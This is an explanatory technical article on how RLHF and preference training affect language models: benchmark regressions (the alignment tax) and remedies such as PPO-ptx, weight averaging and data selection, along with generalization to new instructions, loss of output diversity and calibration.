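Training a model to give answers that people prefer can make it worse at other tasks. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax. When OpenAI was developing InstructGPT, training with PPO lowered the models' scores on public tests of reading comprehension and translation.

Questions about a supplied passage made up less than 3% of OpenAI's customer prompts, so the losses affected few customers directly. Ouyang and colleagues were more concerned that if training a model to follow people's intentions makes it less capable, some developers will skip the training and use the unaligned model. They wanted to avoid creating that incentive, especially once AI systems become much more capable.

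### InstructGPT's benchmark scores

The table compares four 175-billion-parameter models. In SQuADv2 and QuAC, models answer questions about a passage, though some questions cannot be answered from it. DROP's questions about a passage also require steps such as comparing numbers. All three use F1, which measures how many words a model's answer shares with the expected one. The translation score, BLEU, measures overlap with a human translation. In HellaSwag, models choose which of four endings best fits a short description, and in RTE they judge whether a passage supports a conclusion. Scores on these two are percentages of correct answers. Zero-shot prompts, unlike few-shot ones, include no solved examples.

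| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| QuAC, few-shot | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, few-shot | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

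Plain PPO lowered the model's score by about 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 in translation. PPO-ptx, the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and most of the few-shot losses on DROP and in translation. It also scored higher than GPT-3 on the last three tests. It did not restore the zero-shot DROP score, which was already low after supervised fine-tuning.

The SFT column shows OpenAI's 16-epoch baseline. PPO started from a separate model, so the difference between the SFT and PPO columns does not come from reinforcement learning alone.

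### Mixing pretraining text into PPO

PPO-ptx combines two kinds of training. For each small group of answers, it calculates how PPO would change the model's parameters. It also calculates how next-token training on passages from GPT-3's pretraining data would change them, and then applies both changes together. The objective becomes:

*objective = average net reward + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text*

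OpenAI set γ to 27.8. Suppose a parameter change raises the average net reward by 0.10 but lowers the average log-probability of pretraining text by 0.01. The pretraining term, weighted by γ, falls by about 0.28, so the objective falls by about 0.18 and training works against the change.

In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, coefficients of 20 or more reversed the regressions on SQuADv2 and DROP, though raising the coefficient also lowered the reward. A coefficient of 27.8 worked well for all three model sizes, and labelers' ratings hardly depended on the exact value.

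With four passages of pretraining text for every answer, the model often became worse at predicting such text as training went on. Using 32 passages seemed to improve labelers' ratings but made training several times longer. OpenAI settled on eight, which doubled the training time.

A stronger KL penalty would have been a simpler remedy, since it also discourages the policy from changing. The researchers tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model without any pretraining text, using GPT-3 as the reference model and raising the penalty's coefficient to as much as 2.0, 100 times the usual value. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply.

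A likely reason is that the KL penalty compares the two models only on the policy's own answers to customers' prompts. It doesn't directly limit changes in how the policy handles other text, such as a French sentence in a translation test. Pretraining passages cover a much wider range of text. But OpenAI ran this experiment only on its smallest model, so larger ones might respond differently.

PPO-ptx did not noticeably reduce labelers' preference for the models, but it lost part of PPO's improvement on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, the largest GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 25% of the time, compared with 75% for PPO and 69% for PPO-ptx. At 1.3 billion parameters, the rates were 19%, 52% and 29%, so adding pretraining text removed most of the improvement. This may be because the same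 misconceptions are common in web text.

### Anthropic's "alignment bonus"

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic averaged accuracy on seven tests, including general knowledge, school science, trivia and predicting the last word of a passage. RLHF lowered the scores of small models but raised the zero-shot scores of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The larger models' few-shot scores stayed about the same. The researchers called the gains an "alignment bonus". Unlike OpenAI, they did not mix pretraining text into reinforcement learning.

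They found a similar pattern in programming. They took models already fine-tuned on Python code and gave them the usual RLHF training, which included almost no code. On HumanEval, a test of writing short functions from descriptions, small models got worse and large ones improved. However, the base coding model did slightly better than the RLHF model when its prompt included a couple of code examples.

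The bonus seems to come mainly from identifying what a test requires, since examples in the prompt can bring a similar benefit. It still helps people who give instructions without examples, but it is weak evidence that RLHF gave the models new knowledge or skills.

Two factors also complicate the comparison between small and large models. Anthropic collected its human feedback on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited large models better. It also listed the answer options in multiple-choice prompts, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones.

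### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. OpenAI concluded that RLHF had not substantially changed the base model's capability.

Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15, and some changes in each direction were larger than the change in the average. The table shows some of the largest.

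| Exam | Base model | RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AMC 12 (mathematics contest) | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| US chemistry olympiad, local exam | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| SAT Writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |

Much of this variation is probably noise. The AMC 12 has 25 questions, so the model's 12-percentage-point gain came from three more correct answers. The changes also show no clear pattern by subject. The model did better on one mathematics exam and worse on another.

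The prompts included solved questions, which made the test fairer to the base model because it did not have to work out the format from an instruction. The model wrote an explanation before choosing an answer. OpenAI did not compare free-response answers because its method for those probably favored a model trained to follow instructions. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 did not lose much exam knowledge overall, but it provides little evidence about tasks such as translation. It also can't show whether RLHF alone was harmless, because the test did not compare versions trained with and without protective measures such as pretraining text.

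### Forgetting, answer format, size and choice of tests

One explanation for the tax is forgetting. Reinforcement learning changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, and the reward does not penalize getting worse at those tasks. Bai and colleagues cite research in which larger models were much less prone to forgetting, and suggest that this helps explain their results.

Larger models did not consistently lose less in OpenAI's tests. With few-shot prompts, plain PPO lowered InstructGPT's SQuADv2 score by 11 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 10 at 6 billion and 18 at 175 billion. Translation scores for the same three models fell by 10, 6 and 13 points. OpenAI had the resources to test only two learning rates on the largest model, so less careful tuning may have added to its losses.

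The two companies also used different tests. InstructGPT's scores fell most on tasks where the model had to write an answer, whereas most of Anthropic's tests were multiple-choice. Anthropic's large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test used in both studies, InstructGPT's few-shot score fell by only about 3 points under plain PPO. Multiple-choice tests may therefore miss much of the damage, or their scores may simply be unaffected by a new style of answer.

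That second possibility matters because F1 rewards brevity as well as accuracy. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". Suppose a model replies, "The second largest group was 25 to 44." All three expected words are there, but they make up only three of the eight words in the reply. If the program counts every word, precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and the score is:

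*F1 = 2 × (0.375 × 1) / (0.375 + 1) = 0.55*

The reply is correct but gets just over half the full score. OpenAI's program also discarded everything after the first line break, so a model that put an introduction on its own line would score close to zero. Labelers may well prefer full sentences to fragments, and a model that has learned this preference will do worse on such a test even if it reads as well as before.

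If answer format is the problem, solved examples should help, because they show the model what kind of answer to give. The table shows how many points each 175-billion-parameter model lost compared with GPT-3 under the same kind of prompt.

| Test and model | Loss, zero-shot | Loss, few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| DROP, SFT | 11.7 | None |
| DROP, PPO | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| DROP, PPO-ptx | 12.3 | 1.9 |
| SQuADv2, PPO | 20.6 | 17.8 |

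On DROP, adding four solved passages to the prompt removed the SFT model's entire regression and most of PPO-ptx's. The low zero-shot scores therefore probably reflect how the models answered more than their ability. On SQuADv2, examples made little difference to plain PPO's score, and its translation regression was nearly as large with examples as without. Forgetting is a better explanation for these regressions, though PPO may also have made the model less likely to copy the style of examples.

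The success of PPO-ptx does not show whether benchmark scores fall because the model loses knowledge or because it stops giving short answers. Pretraining text would help a model retain knowledge, but it also contains many documents with short answers, so it would help the model retain that format too.

Bai and colleagues describe a related measurement problem. Reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers a model is likely to give, so the answers accepted by a test with a fixed answer set may all become unlikely. When they asked models to complete sentences such as "The CEO was a", RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as ordinary ones to use a gendered word such as "father". A gender bias test that relied on those words would have measured mostly noise.

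### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

PPO-ptx requires access to the pretraining data and much more computation. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, studied a cheaper remedy. They averaged each of the model's weights, or parameters, before and after RLHF:

*averaged weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after*

If a weight was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.60 after, then α = 0.2 gives 0.52. The developer can try several values of α after training has finished, without retraining the model.

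The main experiments used OpenLLaMA, an open 3-billion-parameter model. The researchers first fine-tuned it on ChatGPT conversations, then trained it on Anthropic's preference data with rejection sampling. As the reward rose, scores in translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while commonsense scores rose at first and then fell.

Averaging, stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights, and penalizing changes to the model's predictions all reduced the tax, but they also reduced the reward. Averaging gave a better balance between the two than nearly all the other methods, including one that averages weights during training.

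In experiments with PPO, averaging the trained model's weights with the original model's did better than a stronger KL penalty, which agrees with OpenAI's test. InstructGPT's own training used a running average of the weights, but this did not have the same effect as averaging with the original model, because at OpenAI's settings the starting weights would have counted for less than 2% of the average by the end of training.

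OpenLLaMA's pretraining data is public, so Lin and colleagues could also compare averaging with the approach behind PPO-ptx. They added up to four times as much pretraining text as preference-training text. This worked better than averaging for reading comprehension but worse for commonsense and translation. However, the added text was only slightly more than 0.1% of the pretraining data. If OpenAI's passages were full length, InstructGPT trained on roughly ten times that share, so the experiment does not show that averaging would have beaten PPO-ptx for InstructGPT.

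The researchers then improved on a single average by averaging only the first eight of the model's 26 layers, which raised both the reward and the benchmark scores. They suggest that early layers represent basic features of language that many tasks share, so combining two versions gives the model more features to use on every task.

Their final method divides the layers into three groups and gives each its own value of α, keeping the average of the three values fixed. To choose the values, they collect high-reward answers from the RLHF model and find the mixture that makes those answers most probable. This step needs no examples from the tasks they want to protect.

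They applied it to two public 7-billion-parameter chat models trained with DPO. The AlpacaEval scores are win rates against GPT-4, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | AlpacaEval | Reading | Commonsense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1 | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| With averaged weights | 9.3 | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| With averaged weights | 11.5 | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

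Every score improved, but the benchmark gains were at most 1.5 points. These figures do not include the models' scores before DPO, so they do not show what share of the tax was recovered by averaging. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces the tax but does not eliminate it.

### Choosing which comparisons to train on

Some preference comparisons may lower benchmark scores more than others. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to identify the more damaging comparisons before training. They used DPO and measured the alignment tax on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

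Their method, BALIGN, gives each comparison a risk score based on three features:

- **The starting model's existing preference.** BALIGN compares the average log-probability per token of the preferred and rejected answers. If the model already strongly favors the preferred answer, the comparison has little to teach. If it strongly favors the rejected one, reversing that preference may take a large change to the parameters.
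- **The difference in length.** When one answer is much longer, the training signal can reflect length more than quality.
- **Similarity to the tasks being protected.** BALIGN measures how much vocabulary a comparison shares with general test questions. Comparisons with less in common should interfere less with those tasks.

To test the features separately, the researchers sorted Anthropic's comparisons by each one, divided them into five equal groups, and trained a separate 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on each group. When they sorted by the model's existing preference, training on the lowest-risk group reduced the average benchmark score by 0.08 points, and training on the highest-risk group reduced it by 3.48. When they sorted by length, the corresponding losses were 0.38 and 2.19 points. Similarity had no clear effect on benchmark losses, but the models learned less about preferences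 from the most similar comparisons. Because the groups were equal in size, these differences came from which comparisons the models saw rather than how many.

The researchers then combined the features and kept the lowest-risk 5% of the helpfulness comparisons. The table shows the results for the same Llama model. Preference accuracy is how often the model assigned a higher probability to the answer people preferred than to the one they rejected.

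| Measure | Before DPO | All comparisons | Random 5% | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 80.6 | 70.7 | 80.2 | 78.5 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.9 | 76.3 | 83.2 | 85.6 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 66.5 | 62.8 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| Average of all five tests | 76.9 | 71.5 | 74.8 | 76.0 |
| Preference accuracy | 61.6 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 66.3 |

Training on all the comparisons lowered the benchmark average by 5.35 points and the score for following precise instructions by almost 10 points. With the selected comparisons, the average fell by only 0.86 points, and preference accuracy was slightly higher than with the full dataset.

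Using less data accounts for much of this improvement. A random 5% of the data reduced the loss to 2.09 points, achieving nearly three-quarters of the improvement from the selected 5%. Selection reduced the loss further and raised preference accuracy by 1.5 points over the random sample.

The size of the loss also depended on the starting model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lost 2.31 points when trained on the full dataset, 1.13 on the random sample and 0.38 on the selected one.

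The experiment probably overestimates the benchmark regression from careful training. Kim and colleagues trained for three epochs, while Lin and colleagues chose a DPO model trained for one epoch at one-fifth of the learning rate. The comparisons were also between answers from Anthropic's 2022 models, not from the models being trained, so a recent model may have to become worse in some respects to imitate the preferred answers.

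The evidence for BALIGN is also limited. The researchers tuned its settings on held-out questions from the same five benchmarks, so it may protect other abilities less well. They also measured preferences by the probabilities a model assigned to existing answers, and did not have people or a model judge compare new ones. This is a limitation because a model can rank two existing answers correctly and still write a poor one.

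In DPO experiments by Ivison and colleagues, Tülu 2's benchmark average fell when the model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes but rose when it was trained on UltraFeedback. This supports the broader point that the choice of data affects benchmark regressions.

### The tax in recent training recipes

Recent training recipes still cause such losses, but developers often describe them as trade-offs between skills. The trade-off Xiaomi calls a "see-saw" can arise without any human preference data, so the losses from preference training are one case of a more general problem. A preference stage can still cause regressions itself, as it did when Amazon used unsuitable prompts for Rufus-Air.

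Comparing a base model with the finished one, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, would now be less informative because reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can raise scores enough to hide a loss from preference training. To measure any such loss, a developer needs scores from immediately before and after the preference stage.

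## Transfer to new instructions, output diversity and calibration

Most benchmarks score one answer to a familiar kind of question, so they do not show whether a model will follow instructions unlike those it trained on, how much its answers to the same question vary, or whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

### French and code in InstructGPT

At least 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, and very little of it concerned code. Even so, InstructGPT could write a story in French about a frog and explain the purpose of a list in a short program. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general notion of following instructions. That would be valuable because people cannot supervise every possible task.

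The evidence that InstructGPT can follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code is a few examples on hand-picked prompts, and the researchers did not measure how often it does so. It often answered in English when the instruction was in another language, and its explanation of a program in one example was not quite right. GPT-3 could also do such tasks with careful prompting, so InstructGPT probably carried over a habit of doing what the user asks rather than gaining new knowledge of French or code.

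That habit is of little use in a language the model can barely write. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 23 open models the same kinds of open-ended prompts in 13 languages. The smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, produced incoherent text in some non-English languages. The study measured how varied the answers were, not how well they followed instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about transfer.

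### RLHF and SFT on unfamiliar inputs

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran a more systematic test in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They compared SFT, RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling, all based on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer.

The researchers used news articles to test the models that had learned to summarize Reddit posts. To test the models that had learned to follow general instructions, they used two unfamiliar sets of prompts: AlpacaEval, which draws on several public datasets, and Sequential Instructions, where each prompt contains several steps that often build on one another.

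RLHF beat SFT on every test, familiar or not. But a model can do better on new inputs simply because it was better to begin with, so the researchers also measured how far each model's win rate fell:

*generalization gap = win rate on familiar inputs − win rate on unfamiliar inputs*

The gap measures how far performance falls, so a model that drops from 50% to 40% has the same 10-point gap as one that drops from 30% to 20%, even though the first is better throughout. RLHF and SFT had similar gaps on news articles and AlpacaEval. RLHF's gap was much smaller only on Sequential Instructions, the hardest of the three changes. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers directly, though, RLHF's lead grew by about 3.5 points between the familiar instructions and AlpacaEval.

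The conclusion that RLHF generalizes better therefore depends mostly on one test. RLHF models also tend to write longer answers, which model judges often rate higher, and a prompt with several steps can be answered at length.

In summarization, the model that wrote the summaries limited transfer to news. The reward model predicted people's choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news, where people also agree less often. Best-of-16 sampling, which uses the reward model to choose among the SFT model's summaries, had the same gap between Reddit and news as SFT alone.

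Later work suggests that SFT's weakness on new inputs comes partly from its data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes this weakness to training prompts that never change, which lead a model to rely on their exact wording. With varied prompts and worked reasoning in the demonstrations, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) finds, in a simplified theoretical model, that SFT handles new problems well if the methods they require appeared often enough in the demonstrations. Neither result concerns open-ended requests, but both are consistent with FLAN's gains from training on more types of task.

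### Measuring how varied the answers are

Kirk and colleagues also found a cost, which was a loss of output diversity. To measure diversity, researchers ask a model the same thing many times and compare the answers. A common method turns each answer into a vector with an embedding model and calculates the cosine similarity of every pair:

*diversity = 1 − average similarity of all pairs*

Suppose a model answers a request for a metaphor about time with "Time is a river", "Time is a flowing river" and "Time is a thief". If the two river answers have a similarity of 0.96 and each has a similarity of 0.60 to the thief answer, the average similarity is (0.96 + 0.60 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.72 and the diversity is 1 - 0.72 = 0.28. If the third answer were also a river metaphor, with a similarity of 0.96 to each of the others, the diversity would fall to 0.04.

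Kirk and colleagues compared 16 summaries of each Reddit post and found much less diversity after RLHF than after SFT, both by this measure and by a count of distinct word sequences. A third measure, based on whether sentences contradict one another, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, which suggests that RLHF gave the model a preferred style.

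In initial tests on general instructions, the researchers saw no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspected that their measures, designed for short texts, did not work on longer answers. Their evidence of a loss of diversity therefore comes from summarization, not from general instruction following.

### Similar answers within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

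Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The researchers did not establish why. Shared training data is one possible cause, so the similarity between models is not by itself evidence against RLHF.

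In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that the study had no suitable baseline. It compared answers to the same request only with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ. Answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, even when their ideas differ. In the critics' tests, 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

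The critics also disputed its best-known example, in which metaphors about time appeared to form two clusters, rivers and weavers. In the original researchers' data, 90.2% of answers used a river, 3.3% used weaving, and the rest were scattered among many less common images. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics the critics tried.

Davey and colleagues supplied a human baseline by using prompts that about three volunteers had each answered.

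| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, asked repeatedly | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, because no person answered the same question 50 times. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people by 0.093, less than half the gap between repeated answers from one model and answers from different people. The models' answers were more alike in every language except Basque, where people's were. The models wrote about four times as much as people did, but cutting all answers to 500 characters barely changed the gap between one model's repeated answers and different people's answers.

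The comparison with one model sampled repeatedly still matters in practice because, as Davey and colleagues point out, people usually hear from many others but may all consult the same model.

### Why rewards concentrate the answers

Reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward. Suppose three jokes about coffee have reward scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. A policy that tells each joke equally often averages 1.9, and one that always tells the first averages 2.0, so the best policy is to repeat the first joke, even if the difference in scores is too small for anyone to notice. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and show that it is unavoidable when training maximizes reward alone.

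The KL penalty prevents complete collapse, but a weak one still lets small differences in reward produce large differences in probability. The penalty also doesn't spread probability evenly among equally good answers. For example, if the reference model gives one correct solution a probability of 9%, another 1%, and wrong answers 90% in total, and correct solutions earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, training with a weak penalty moves nearly all the probability to the correct solutions. It keeps their ratio at nine to one, so the first ends up with about 90% and the second with about 10%.

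*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), shows that common settings, including weak KL penalties and equal rewards for correct answers, lead to concentrated policies. This may be why strengthening the penalty does not reliably restore diversity. When Kirk and colleagues strengthened it, quality fell as expected, but the diversity of answers to the same prompt also fell.

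Labelers may add to the problem by preferring familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and describe the reward as:

*reward = true quality + α × log ref(y | x)*

Here α measures the strength of the bias, and ref is the probability a base model gives the answer. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy raises the reference probability of each answer to a power:

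*best(y | x) ∝ ref(y | x)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β*

Suppose three equally good jokes have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α equals β, so γ is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing these by their total gives new probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The most common joke becomes more likely even though it is no better than the others.

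To look for this bias, *Verbalized Sampling* uses 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in NVIDIA's series. The two answers in each pair had equal ratings for correctness. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The paper estimates α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

This is good evidence that familiarity and ratings are linked, but the link may not be entirely due to bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more probable. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so they do not show how much sharpening to expect in a real training run.

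### Losses at each training stage

Training stages other than preference training can also reduce diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured diversity at each stage for three lines of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows changes as percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
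|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its output diversity during SFT, when it was trained on about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. Instruct started from the Think model after SFT and recovered some diversity by training on examples from more sources, but DPO later removed much of that gain. The researchers conclude that the training data largely determines the stage at which diversity is lost, although the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the data because Instruct started from a model that had already lost diversity.

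None of these lines used PPO with a reward model trained on human comparisons, so the table does not measure the effect of RLHF in its original form. It does show any loss of diversity from SFT, which a comparison of RLHF with SFT leaves out.

Diversity fell more in meaning than in wording. On story prompts, Think used a wider variety of phrases than the base model, but its stories were much more alike.

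### When less variety is better

A question such as "What is the capital of France?" has one correct answer, so naming a variety of cities is not useful. Some of the base model's diversity consists of mistakes, and removing those is an improvement. On grade-school mathematics, the base Olmo 3 model answered correctly 56% of the time and the finished Think model 93%.

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only, to see how much of the loss came from removing wrong answers. For short Python programs, 38% of the loss remained, so most of the missing variety had come from programs that didn't work. For prompts with precise instructions, 83% remained, so those models had lost many acceptable ways to answer.

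Creative writing shows the trade-off most clearly. The base model's 16 stories per prompt were as varied as about 6.9 completely different stories, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models, but a model judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. A person who wants one story is probably better off with a finished model, while a teacher whose students all ask for one may receive many versions of the same plot.

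Brainstorming has the same problem, and so does generating many examples to train or test another model. The problem is more serious for questions about contested values, because a narrow set of answers can leave out minority views. Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity on prompts from PRISM. It lost about as much on TruthfulQA, but those questions are about common misconceptions, so much of that narrowing may be desirable.

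### Getting variety back

Changing how a model picks tokens has done little to restore diversity. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which allows less likely tokens when the model is unsure, at a high temperature, a setting that makes choices more random, but 61% of pairs of answers from the same model still had a similarity above 0.8. Turning off Think's reasoning did not restore diversity either, and it made the model less accurate.

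Changing the prompt works better. In verbalized sampling, the user asks a model for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. A request for one joke tends to produce the most typical one, but a request for several should produce a range. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of ordinary prompts and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

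Asking for the probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with asking for all the answers at once without probabilities. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers to simple questions, it covered 89.8% of the possibilities without stating probabilities and 84.3% when stating them. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 88.6% and 89.8%. Much of the benefit probably comes from requesting several answers together, which lets the model avoid repeating itself.

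Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably increased diversity. Karouzos and colleagues tested only the removal of reasoning, so these results weaken their conclusion that changes made after training cannot solve the problem alone. But prompting depends on users knowing to ask for alternatives.

Developers can also change the training. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty, which produced more varied stories. GPT-4 also rated the model's answers to unfamiliar prompts higher than those of a model trained with ordinary RLHF. GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, which changes the reward so that the optimal policy has several peaks instead of one.

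### Confidence before and after training

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average those differences, weighted by group size.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 (80%) right. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The differences between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

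OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report measured calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Calibration error rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 after PPO training. GPT-4's average exam score barely changed, so a model's confidence can become a less reliable sign of whether it is right even when its accuracy stays about the same.

One explanation is the way rewards work. Suppose that, for a certain kind of question, a model can tell only that option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30% of the time. A base model should give A a probability of 70%. But if training rewards correct answers, always choosing A earns more than choosing it 70% of the time. The policy's probability for A therefore moves toward 100%, even though A is still right only 70% of the time. The probability now reflects how often the model will choose A rather than how likely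 A is to be correct. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) likewise describes RLHF as skewing a model's probabilities toward its more likely answers.

A model can also express doubt in words, and preference training can improve this. In one TruthfulQA experiment, Ouyang and colleagues told models to reply "I have no comment" when unsure. The PPO models tended to give true but uninformative answers instead of confident false ones, and were better at this than GPT-3. The result depended on that instruction, and raters who favor assertive answers could teach a model to sound confident when it is unsure.

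A third sign of confidence is agreement among repeated answers, but it becomes less informative as diversity falls. On grade-school mathematics, the finished Think model's 16 answers to a question were only about as varied as 1.3 distinct answers. Most of the answers were correct, but a model that repeats itself this consistently gives users less warning when it is wrong.

When a question has no single right answer, researchers can check whether the spread of a model's answers matches a target. For instance, if half of a group prefers tea, a model simulating that group should choose tea about half the time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that answers could be too similar or too varied, depending on the model and dataset. Supervised fine-tuning on examples from the target brought the spread closer to it in both cases.
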